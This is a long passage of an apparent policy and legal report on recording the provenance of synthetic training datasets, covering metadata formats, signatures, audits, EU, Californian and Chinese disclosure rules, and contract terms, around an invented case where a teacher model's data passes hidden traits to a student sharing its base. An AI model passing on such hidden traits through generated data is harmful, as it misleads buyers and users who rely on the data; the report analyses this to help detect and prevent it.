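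NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, now requires dataset authors to complete Croissant's "Responsible AI" metadata fields, which cover matters such as limitations, biases and intended use. Reviewers will see a flag on submissions that lack them (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). The rule doesn't apply to private sales.

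SPDX began as a format for listing the components of software. Version 3.0.1 (SPDX, 2024) requires a dataset's record to include `originatedBy`, `builtTime`, `releaseTime` and `datasetType`, among other fields. The permitted values of `datasetType` describe the structure of the data, such as text or images, and none identifies data as synthetic. The teacher's instructions and the filtering rule fit most naturally in `dataCollectionProcess` and `dataPreprocessing`, two optional free-text fields.

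SPDX's *RelationshipType* also provides links between records. A seller could record that the teacher is a `descendantOf` its base model and `generates` the dataset, and the buyer could add that its student is `trainedOn` that dataset. These links would capture distillation, which most of the family trees drawn from Hugging Face leave out, but SPDX does not require them. In January, SPDX (2026) published a release candidate of version 3.1 for testing. It updates the AI and dataset profiles and, according to Bennet (2026) in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, increases the number of relationship types from 59 to 76.

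SPDX requires two entries for the dataset's licence, but a seller can fill both with `NoAssertionLicense`. A seller can use that value if it investigated but could not reach a conclusion, never tried to, or chose to withhold the answer, and a buyer would want to treat these cases very differently.

CycloneDX, another format for software components, offers a "machine-learning bill of materials". CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* identifies Alibaba's Qwen-7B by its Hugging Face address and a 40-character code for the exact revision, both in the `purl` field. It lists Alibaba Cloud as the `manufacturer` and Hugging Face as the `supplier`. The same distinction would also help to separate a data reseller from whoever generated the data. A CycloneDX example lists a model's base under `pedigree.ancestors` and its training data under `modelCard.modelParameters.datasets`. The model card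 is recommended but not required, according to SBoM, the documentation for a software library that implements the format.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed signed "content credentials" mainly for images and video. For a text dataset, the credential goes in a separate file. According to C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the value `c2pa.trainedAlgorithmicData` marks model output that isn't media, and the credential may include the prompt as an `inputTo` ingredient. A fine-tuned model's credential should list the base model and the fine-tuning data. The guidance also suggests recording intermediate checkpoints, which would help a buyer discover that two models with different names came from the same earlier model.

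A C2PA credential can also state whether anyone may train on a model's output. If it states a ban, a buyer that received the credential with the data could hardly deny knowing about the ban. But a seller can copy the text into a new file without the credential.

The Open Source Security Foundation's model signing format has the narrowest purpose. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed list of files, which can include datasets as well as weights, with a hash for each file. Fields for the sources of training data were only planned when the format came out.

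| Format | Teacher and its base | Instructions, prompts, filtering | Dates and licence | Tests | Check for altered files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets, model cards | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text | None |
| Hugging Face | `base_model` (models only) | Free text | `license` | `model-index` (models only) | Revision code |
| Data & Trust Alliance, 2023 elements | Source, lineage | Generation method | Generation date, legal rights | None | None |
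| Croissant 1.1 | `prov:wasAttributedTo` | `prov:wasGeneratedBy`, `prov:wasDerivedFrom` | `datePublished`, `license` (required) | `dataBiases`, `dataLimitations` | `sha256` |
| SPDX 3.0.1 | `generates`, `descendantOf` | `dataCollectionProcess`, `dataPreprocessing` | `builtTime`, `releaseTime`, `hasDeclaredLicense` (required) | `knownBias` | `verifiedUsing` |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | `purl`, `pedigree.ancestors` | Free text | `licenses` | `quantitativeAnalysis` | `hashes`, `signature` |
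| C2PA | Ingredients | `inputTo` for the prompt | Signing time, permitted uses | As an attachment | Hash and signature |
| OpenSSF | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Hash and signature |

### Why a valid signature can cover a false record

A provenance record describes where data or a model came from. A signature proves that nobody has changed the record since the seller signed it. Neither proves that the description was true when the seller wrote it, though "signed provenance" is easily misread as meaning that the description has been verified.

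Suppose D is the dataset and A is the seller's account of how it was made. The seller combines the hash of the dataset with the account,

M = (hash(D), A)

and signs M with a private key that only the seller has. The buyer computes the hash of the file it received, compares it with the one in M, and uses the seller's public key to check the signature.

In the closed-teacher version of the invented case, the seller could falsely write in A that the teacher was Qwen3. Both checks would still succeed, because the buyer has received exactly the file and the account that the seller signed. If someone later changed one digit in a solution, the hashes would no longer match. Correcting the teacher's name would also make the signature fail, just as altering a true account would.

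A signature is still useful in a dispute if the buyer knows whose key made it, because the seller then can't easily deny having made the claim. OpenSSF's format accepts self-signed certificates and bare keys, which do not by themselves establish the signer's identity.

An honest seller can also sign a false record. A contractor may have used a different model from the one it reported, or the model's provider may have switched a customer it suspected of distillation to a weaker model without telling them. Records can also contain simple mistakes. The opening example in MLCommons' specification gives two `sha256` values of 32 characters, though a SHA-256 hash written in hexadecimal has 64.

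Checking whether a record is true takes evidence from outside the record. C2PA allows for attestation, which uses secure hardware to verify the software and device that created a file. If the teacher model has open weights, an auditor can also repeat part of the work by loading the recorded model, entering the recorded instructions and prompts, and checking whether the same solutions come out. This works best if the seller recorded its software versions and random seeds. Otherwise, the auditor can check only whether the solutions are about as probable under that model as would be expected if it had generated them.

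The auditor doesn't need to repeat everything. If 1 percent of the solutions came from another source, the chance that a random sample of 300 would contain none of them is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So if all 300 solutions match, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of the dataset came from the recorded teacher. At the earlier figures of 2,000 tokens a solution and $15 per million tokens, regenerating the sample would cost $9. The confidence estimate assumes that the auditor would recognise any solution from elsewhere. The test also cannot detect biased filtering, because every solution the seller kept could be genuine. To detect it, the auditor would also need the rejected solutions.

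### How complete records are in practice

The largest audits come from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace datasets back to their sources. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. They found licence omission rates above 70 percent and error rates above 50 percent on popular hosting sites.

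The group's later study, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80 percent of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. A buyer who checks only the finished dataset's licence can easily miss conditions attached to its sources. The same could happen with synthetic data if the record gives the dataset's licence but not the teacher model's.

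Popular releases tend to have more complete records. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 percent had content in every section the site suggests, compared with 7.9 percent of datasets with no downloads. For models, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards and found that developers usually filled in the training section but often neglected evaluation and limitations.

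Newer studies don't suggest much improvement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores large developers out of 100 on what they disclose, reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes to the questions and the list of companies may explain part of the fall, but training data remained among the subjects companies disclosed least about. In 2026, Jewitt and colleagues' audit of licence texts and Wei and colleagues' search for parent models also found large gaps.

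All of these studies cover public releases or disclosures, so they don't measure how often the seller of a private dataset tells the buyer which teacher model generated it or what instructions it was given. Private records could be better, since a buyer spending $400,000 can insist on answers. But the Chinese accounts of contractors who used scripts to fill in most of an order suggest that some buyers don't get reliable answers.

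### A record for the invented case

If the shared base in the open-weight version of the invented case is Qwen3-8B, an honest record from the seller might contain the following entries. The last column shows which of the machine-readable or signed formats would require each entry in a dataset record.

| Item | Seller's entry | Required by |
|---|---|---|
| Name and creator | Worked Solutions 1.0, with the seller's name | Croissant, SPDX |
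| Dates | Generated March 2–6, 2026; released March 20 | SPDX; Croissant for release only |
| Dataset licence | Training allowed, resale forbidden | Croissant, SPDX |
| Teacher | Seller's own model, version 2, with a hash of its weights | **No format** |
| Teacher's base model | Qwen3-8B, with its revision code | **No format** |
| Teacher's fine-tuning | 12,000 solutions written by staff | **No format** |
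| Teacher's instructions | Full system prompt, sampling settings and random seeds | **No format** |
| Source of the problems | 60,000 from contractors, whose use of AI the seller did not check | **No format** |
| Filtering | Removed 9,940 wrong solutions and 60 with offensive text | **No format** |
| Teacher's licence | Apache 2.0 | **No format** |
| Tests | Accuracy only; none for hidden traits | **No format** |
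| File integrity | SHA-256 hash and the seller's signature | C2PA, OpenSSF |

If a data seller supplied a separate record of the teacher model, SPDX would also require the model's licence, and C2PA's guidance would also call for its base model and fine-tuning data. But neither format requires the seller to provide that record.

The buyer would have seen the risk if the record had included two of the entries that no format requires. The teacher and the buyer's own model both descend from Qwen3-8B, and nobody had tested the solutions for hidden traits. The buyer could have trained two small trial students before using the data, or asked the seller to regenerate the solutions with a teacher from another family.

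In the closed-teacher version, the seller couldn't complete some of these entries. It can record its own instructions, but it doesn't know the closed model's base, its fine-tuning or any hidden instructions the provider adds. An honest record would list these as unknown instead of leaving them blank. Naming the teacher would also reveal that the seller had broken the provider's terms, which gives the seller a strong reason to falsify that entry.

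### Secrecy, cost and disclosure to an auditor

Sellers have legitimate reasons to keep parts of a record private. A carefully written system prompt or filtering rule may be most of what distinguishes one seller's data from another's, and a rival who knew the full method could copy it. Publishing the method would also destroy any trade secret in it. Sellers have a weaker reason to hide the base model's name, because the name alone reveals little about how to make the data.

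A seller can share the sensitive entries with the buyer under a confidentiality agreement, or only with an independent auditor. The auditor could read the instructions, repeat a sample of the work and report the result without revealing the instructions to the buyer. It could also compare the two companies' base models and tell the buyer only whether they match. Using an auditor might reduce a buyer's fear of learning too much about the data's origin, though a court could treat the buyer as knowing what the auditor learned if the auditor was acting as the buyer's agent.

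The seller can also fix a secret entry in place without revealing it. At the time of sale, it gives the buyer

c = hash(r, p)

where p is the text of the instructions and r is a long random string. If a dispute arises, the seller gives p and r to an auditor, who recomputes the hash. A match shows that the seller did not rewrite the instructions after the harm. The random string prevents the buyer from guessing a short prompt and checking the guess against c. The seller could still have used a different prompt from the start, so the auditor would also need to regenerate some of the solutions.

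Most of the record costs little to keep if the seller's software saves it during generation. All 60,000 solutions in the example, including the rejected ones, would take up roughly half a gigabyte at 2,000 tokens each. Reconstructing the record a year later could be expensive or impossible, especially if contractors did part of the work. Bennet describes a demonstration tool that builds records from sources such as papers, Hugging Face and GitHub, and flags where those sources conflict on details such as licensing. The tool would help less with a private dataset, which has few public sources to compare.

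Testing and auditing cost more than record-keeping, and a small seller may struggle to pay for them on every order. A sensible compromise would be to require a record of the teacher model, its base model and its instructions for every sale, at least in sealed form, and to reserve full audits for large orders or for sales where the buyer's and seller's models share a base.

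## What the law makes developers disclose

Provenance formats are voluntary, so a data seller can leave most of a record blank. The EU's AI Act, California's AB 2013 and China's rules on generative AI now require some disclosure. These laws mostly require the developer of a finished model to inform the public or a regulator, so they seldom help a data buyer find out which model generated the data.

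### The EU AI Act

The Act's disclosure duties fall on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

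Article 53 requires the provider to inform three audiences, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission's AI Office can request the Annex XI technical documentation, which covers the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider obtained and selected it. Companies that build the model into their own products receive a shorter version under Annex XII, which covers the data's type, provenance and curation. The public gets a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

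Neither annex mentions synthetic data. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to demonstrate compliance, includes a documentation form where they list the models and methods they used to generate synthetic data. That entry is for regulators, not for companies building on the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not include the form.

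These duties apply to models released on or after August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

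The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026, left these duties and fines in place. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028.

### Purchased data in the public summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the standard form that providers must use for the public summary. Section 2.5 covers synthetic data "created by or on behalf of the provider" to train a model directly on the outputs of another model, the teacher. The provider must name any teacher model on the market and link to its summary if there is one. It must also give some information about any other teacher, including its own unreleased models.

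A synthetic dataset bought off the shelf appears to belong in a different section, where the provider does not have to name the teacher:

| How the provider got the synthetic data | Section | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Generated it or commissioned it | 2.5 | The name of any teacher on the market, and some information about other teachers |
| Bought a finished private dataset | 2.2.2 | The dataset's name if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
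| Licensed a private dataset from its rightsholder | 2.2.1 | That the provider has such a licence, and the type of media |
| Downloaded a free public dataset | 2.1 | A name and link if the dataset is large, otherwise a general description |

The template's wording strongly suggests that synthetic data bought ready-made belongs in Section 2.2.2, though this is not explicit. Providers are to report synthetic datasets that third parties created on their behalf in Section 2.5 "instead of in Section 2.2.2". That instruction would be unnecessary if all purchased synthetic data belonged in Section 2.5. Section 2.2.2 also gives synthetic data as an example of what a private dataset might contain. However, the template's general instructions limit each dataset to one category, "except in the case of synthetic data". The AI Office could read this exception as requiring two entries, but Section 2.5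 would still cover only data made by or for the provider.

A provider that does not want to name a teacher model therefore has a reason to buy a finished dataset instead of commissioning one. The two could be hard to distinguish if a seller adapts a finished dataset for a customer.

Developers would disclose even less under Section 2.2.1, but it applies only if the seller holds rights in the data or represents someone who does. Generated text often has no copyright owner. The EU also gives a separate right to people who invest in databases, but the Court of Justice held in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) that money spent creating the data, rather than collecting it, does not count towards that investment.

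The Commission requires developers to disclose so little about licensed data because the rightsholders signed the deal and already know about it. That makes sense when a newspaper licenses its archive. But when a seller licenses synthetic data, the company whose model generated the text is usually not a party to the sale, and neither is a publisher whose book the model may have copied.

Section 2.5 also excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data". This could matter for Arcee, whose supplier DatologyAI used a model to rewrite web text. If that counts as creating synthetic data on Arcee's behalf, Arcee would have to identify the model. Arcee could argue that rewriting is cleaning, but that argument seems weak because the Commission's examples are additions, such as text descriptions of images, rather than the replacement of every sentence.

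### Developers that modify someone else's model

Most companies that fine-tune an existing model don't have to publish a summary. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company can use fixed thresholds if it can't be expected to know or estimate the original model's training compute. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these as a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk.

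The buyer in the invented case, which builds on Qwen3-8B, would be far below the threshold. Alibaba says it pretrained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training compute for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed, so the buyer would have to train on about 12 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The 50,000 solutions, at 2,000 tokens each, contain 100 million tokens. Three passes through them would make 300 million, or one 40,000th of the threshold. The Act also counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but generating 50,000 solutions would add very little.

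The guidelines use compute as a proxy for whether a modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", as PYMNTS quotes them. Compute is a poor guide to hidden traits, because a small fine-tuning dataset can pass them on. But a much lower compute threshold would turn many of the people and small companies that publish fine-tuned models into providers, though most of their models probably harm no one.

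A company that crosses the threshold must document only its modification and the new training data. It must also name the model it started from, so the public would learn which model the student was built on even if the teacher was not disclosed.

### California's AB 2013

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and it has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The law covers only systems released since 2022 that Californians can use. Foley & Lardner's *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024) notes that it covers free systems but apparently not systems a company keeps to itself.

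The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the developer bought or licensed any of them. The twelfth is whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development" (California Legislature, 2024). The developer may also explain why it needed the synthetic data, but it doesn't have to name the model that generated it.

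A developer could even argue that the answer is no. The law defines synthetic data generation as a process that uses "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. Rewritten web text fits this definition well, but a model's solutions to a list of problems fit it less clearly because they need not resemble the problems statistically. A developer that bought a finished dataset could also argue that the seller generated the data. A cautious developer would answer yes anyway, because doing so reveals almost nothing.

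AB 2013 covers more fine-tuning than the EU's rule. It counts as a developer anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, as Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill* notes. Fine-tuning is a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, however little compute it takes.

The law sets no penalty of its own. Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* cites a legislative analysis that predicted enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation.

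Companies' published statements about their training data are usually general. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists internally generated data among the model's sources. xAI's card for Grok 4 lists internally generated data and data that third parties produced for xAI. Both cards came out before AB 2013 took effect, but a similar sentence with a few more details might satisfy the law's item on synthetic data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) uses the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of their drawings. The required summary may tell the illustrator where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

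### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late 2025 to stop enforcement of AB 2013. On March 4, 2026, Jesus Bernal, a federal judge in California, refused to block the law while the case continues because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). xAI appealed. It asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, to reverse the decision on November 18, and Popular AI reports that the court had not published a ruling by November 28.

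One of xAI's main arguments is that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. According to Lawfare, the outcome may depend on how strictly the court examines the law. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a lenient test to a rule that required advertisers to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their services. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied the strictest test to a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, and found that those requirements probably violated the First Amendment.

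Whether a developer trained on synthetic data is a factual question that it can answer without taking a position on a political dispute, so AB 2013 looks more like the rule in *Zauderer*. xAI can reply that the summary isn't part of an advertisement, and that few customers choose a chatbot by its training data. California told the court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes a brief that supports the state on this point and argues that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

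xAI also argues that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets, and so take its property without compensation in violation of the Fifth Amendment. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works that it got from other people. This doesn't fully answer xAI, because a selection of other people's material can be a trade secret even if the material itself is not.

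*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) gives California a better reply. The Supreme Court accepted that a pesticide maker's secret data were property, but held that the company had no claim over data it submitted knowing that the law allowed the government to disclose them. Developers have known about AB 2013 since September 2024. xAI's case is stronger for data it selected before then, since the law also covers systems released as far back as 2022.

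The law also requires little detail. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls it "modest on its face" but thinks the constitutional arguments could matter for other laws. A yes-or-no answer about synthetic data is unlikely to reveal a valuable secret. A law that made developers publish a teacher model's full instructions would be much easier to attack for exposing such secrets.

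### China

China's interim rules on generative AI services have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Article 7 requires them to use training data and base models from lawful sources. Under Article 19, they must explain the source, size and type of their training data to regulators during an inspection, but they don't have to tell the public. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

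TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, calls for developers who buy data to have a valid contract with the seller and to review the data. They should not use the data if the seller can't provide assurances about its source, quality and safety, along with supporting evidence. The document is formally voluntary, but regulators rely on it when they assess a service before its public launch.

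This rule comes closer than the others described here to making the seller tell the buyer where the data came from. It doesn't require the seller to name the teacher model or its base, but a buyer could reasonably ask for both as evidence of the source. The accounts on Huxiu suggest that many Chinese sellers of synthetic data provide no such evidence.

### Frontier-safety laws and federal bills

California's other major AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require them to disclose where their training data came from.

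New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53, but even the earlier version created no duty for data sellers. Its distillation provision affected only which developers the act covered.

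Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A regulator might ask about training data during an evaluation, but the measures Transformer describes apply to developers and their models, not to the supply of data. The TRAIN Act, a separate Senate bill, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records. That could help a textbook publisher, but it would not help a buyer of synthetic data find out which base model the teacher model was built on.

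| Law | Who must disclose to whom | Synthetic data | In force | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, to regulators, companies building on the model and the public | Teacher named if the data was made by or for the provider | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available in California, to the public | Whether they used synthetic data generation | January 2026 | Probably $2,500 per violation |
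| China's interim rules | Providers of public services, to regulators | Not mentioned separately | August 2023 | Suspension of the service |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the public and the state | None | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models, to the public and the state | None | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

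### What the laws would reveal in the invented case

In the open-weight version, the buyer would not have to disclose anything about the purchase under the AI Act, because its fine-tuning is far too small to make it a provider. Alibaba has to publish a summary for Qwen3 itself, but it has until August 2027 because it released the model in April 2025.

If Californians can use the buyer's product, AB 2013 would require the buyer to disclose more. The buyer would have to state that it purchased a dataset and identify the source or owner, possibly just by giving the seller's name. It would probably also report using synthetic data. A person harmed by the product could then learn that the seller exists, but not that the teacher and the product share a base model, or that the seller never tested for hidden traits.

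In China, a regulator could require the buyer to explain where the data came from. Under the 2024 document, the buyer should also have obtained evidence of that source from the seller before training. Whether that evidence revealed the shared base would depend on how much the buyer asked. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply to a model of this size.

If the buyer had instead trained its own general-purpose model from scratch and sold access to it in Europe, it would need to publish a summary. It could describe solutions it bought ready-made as English-language synthetic text, but if it had commissioned them, it would have to report on the teacher. The teacher is the seller's own fine-tuned model and is not on the market, so the buyer might give only a general description of it. The template does not expressly require the buyer to name Qwen3-8B as the teacher's base.

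### Do data sellers have to disclose anything?

These duties can also apply to sellers. The European Commission treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market even if a company uses it only internally, as long as that use is essential to a product or service the company supplies to others. A firm that trained its own large model and sold the model's output to European customers might therefore be a provider. The seller in the invented case would not be a provider, because it only fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 12,000 solutions. Even a seller that did qualify would owe its Annex XII documentation to companies that build the model into their systems, not to those that only buy its output.

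Article 25(4) of the Act requires anyone who supplies tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk AI system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information the provider needs to comply with the Act. Recital 88 mentions components used for training models, so a training dataset arguably qualifies. The provider of a high-risk system must also document the origin of its training data, which gives it a reason to ask the seller about the model that generated it. But Article 25(4) won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it covers only high-risk systems. If a developer buys data for a general-purpose model that another company later builds into a hiring tool, the data seller may be too far removed from that tool for the rule to apply.

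Rules on marking AI output could also help. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text to mark it as artificial in a machine-readable way. According to Wilson Sonsini, systems already on the market in August 2026 had until December 2 to comply. The mark has to show that the text is artificial but not which model generated it. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require a name or code for the service provider in a file's metadata, but a seller can easily pass on the text without it. California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden marks only in images, video and audio.

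None of these laws expressly requires a data seller to tell the buyer the teacher model's lineage. The buyer could still learn it through China's technical document or Article 25(4), but only by asking the right questions.

### Is public disclosure useful?

Critics can fairly object that an ordinary reader learns little from summaries this general. Using synthetic data hardly distinguishes a developer from its competitors. Even naming the teacher model does not reveal its instructions or fine-tuning, where an accidental fault is most likely to have arisen.

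If a developer names the teacher model, a company choosing between two models could check whether the teacher and student share a base, and a researcher who finds a fault in one model could trace which others learned from it. The European Commission expects information about distillation to make markets more competitive, since companies could see how others had used their models. Lying is also riskier when an answer is compulsory, because the AI Office can fine a provider for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a request.

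Having to disclose this information can also discourage developers from keeping honest records. A developer that names a closed model as its teacher gives that model's provider a lead for a claim that the developer broke a ban on training on the model's outputs. Under the AI Act's template, a developer can avoid naming the teacher by buying a finished dataset, which gives it another reason not to ask where the data came from.

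## What the sale contract can promise

Disclosure laws rarely require a data seller to tell the buyer how it generated a dataset, so the buyer has to get that information through the contract. The contract also determines who pays if the data is faulty, mainly through warranties and indemnities. A warranty is a promise that something is true of the goods, with damages owed if it is not. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses if a named event occurs.

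Companies seldom publish the contracts they negotiate for synthetic datasets, so the closest public documents are standard terms and lawyers' model clauses, most of them written for slightly different deals. Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024) covers data services for customers that have not negotiated their own agreement. Mayer Brown's *Synthetic Data as a Deal Asset* (2026) suggests clauses for buying a whole AI company. Terms.Law's *Synthetic-Data Generation Contracts and the Indemnity Language That Actually Allocates Risk* deals directly with synthetic data, but it gives one lawyer's view, on a site that sells contract reviews. A large buyer can probably negotiate better terms than Scale AI's standard ones, but outsiders can't tell how much better.

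### Use and resale

A licence limits what the buyer may do with the data. NVIDIA (2025) lets companies use its Personas dataset only to train and develop AI, and can revoke that permission. Revocation would be a serious problem because a developer can delete the files but can't reliably remove what a finished model learned from them without retraining. A buyer paying $400,000 should therefore insist on the right to keep using models it has already trained. Microsoft's template for data agreements helps by giving the data user a licence to any rights the provider might hold in the trained model.

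Scale AI's customers own the output they pay for but generally may not resell it to unrelated companies. Sellers of synthetic data have a strong reason to want such a ban because they often have no copyright to rely on. But it binds only the buyer, as does a ban on training models on the output.

Scale AI also forbids using the output where an inaccuracy could lead to death or serious injury. A customer that breaks this rule can be liable to Scale AI for indirect losses, which the agreement otherwise largely excludes for both sides.

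### Origin, quality and later faults

Mayer Brown suggests that the seller of an AI company promise that the company had the right to use its synthetic data and complied with the terms of any outside model that generated it. In the closed-teacher version of the invented case, the promise about the model's terms would be false from the start. The buyer could claim for breach of warranty without proving that the seller meant to deceive it, but would still have to prove a loss.

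The firm's suggested promise about quality gives less protection because a seller could truthfully make it without ever testing for hidden traits. The seller would state that it had applied documented quality controls and that its testing had found no material defect.

Sellers' standard terms often promise even less. In a clause in the contract database Law Insider, vAIsual supplies its dataset "as is", with no warranty that it doesn't infringe other people's rights. MOSTLY AI, which offers software for generating synthetic data, limits the remedy for a broken warranty to bringing its service into line with the contract, which would not pay for retraining a customer's model. Taft's *The Expanding Prevalence of AI Clauses in Contracts* reports growing use of warranties about the source, accuracy and ownership of training data, but it too describes company acquisitions.

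A promise about where data came from is more useful if the buyer can check it. Terms.Law recommends that the seller keep a file on the sources of its model's training data and let the buyer read it in confidence. A sample clause in Law Insider's *Data Usage for AI Sample Clauses* requires the seller to show its records on request. Scale AI's agreement gives only Scale AI a right to information, letting it ask customers to show that they are following its rules.

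A seller may also learn of a fault after delivery, perhaps from another customer. Mayer Brown would require prompt notice of any claim about the data's origin, but only until the acquisition closes. A dataset contract could extend this duty to faults and keep it in force for as long as the buyer uses the model. The seller should also have to repeat agreed tests, because a seller that only has to report what it knows has a reason not to look for faults.

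### Indemnities and limits on liability

Scale AI promises to cover claims that its technology or output infringes American intellectual property rights. The promise does not apply if the customer modified the output, combined it with other material or specified how Scale AI should do the work. Training a model on purchased data almost always means combining it with other material, so Scale AI could often dispute a customer's claim under the promise. A user's claim over harmful advice would not be covered, because it is not about intellectual property.

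The customer's indemnity is much broader and covers third-party claims related to the customer's use of the output. If the seller in the invented case used the same wording and the injured user sued the seller, the seller could ask the buyer to pay, even if the seller's data had caused the harm. A court might read the clause more narrowly if the seller had been negligent.

Terms.Law proposes dividing the cost of a claim by cause. The seller would pay to the extent that the claim came from its source data or memorised text, and the buyer to the extent that it came from the buyer's training choices. Subliminal learning is harder to divide this way, because strong transfer usually needs both the seller's data and a student model with a compatible base. The parties could avoid a dispute over each side's share by agreeing on percentages in advance.

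Scale AI caps its total liability at six months' fees. It also excludes losses from inaccurate data, the cost of substitute services, and consequential losses, which are further losses caused by a fault, such as lost sales. Terms.Law argues that the fee is usually the wrong basis for a cap, because the buyer may have to pay for litigation and retraining. It suggests a higher cap for the indemnity, and no cap for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or certain false promises about source data. The contract would also need to exempt the indemnity from any exclusion of indirect losses, or the higher cap might achieve little.

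### If the contract is silent

In the United States, Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) supplies default rules for sales of goods, which it defines as movable things. Most courts exclude intangible property, according to Bexis (2023), so a downloaded dataset may not qualify. But a federal appeals court treated software as goods in *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991). Courts usually ask whether a software contract is mainly for goods or for services, but *Installation Failure* (Gottlieb, 2015) found no national consensus on the answer. A finished dataset sold for a single payment is more likely to count as goods than a commissioned one, where the buyer pays largely for the seller's work.

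If Article 2 applies, a professional seller implicitly promises that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. The seller of the mathematics solutions could argue that they meet this standard because they teach mathematics and pass on the trait strongly only to models with a similar base. The buyer could reply that fine-tuning a popular open-weight model is an ordinary use. The buyer has a stronger case if it told the seller which base it planned to train, because the law also implies a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose when the seller has reason to know that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement.

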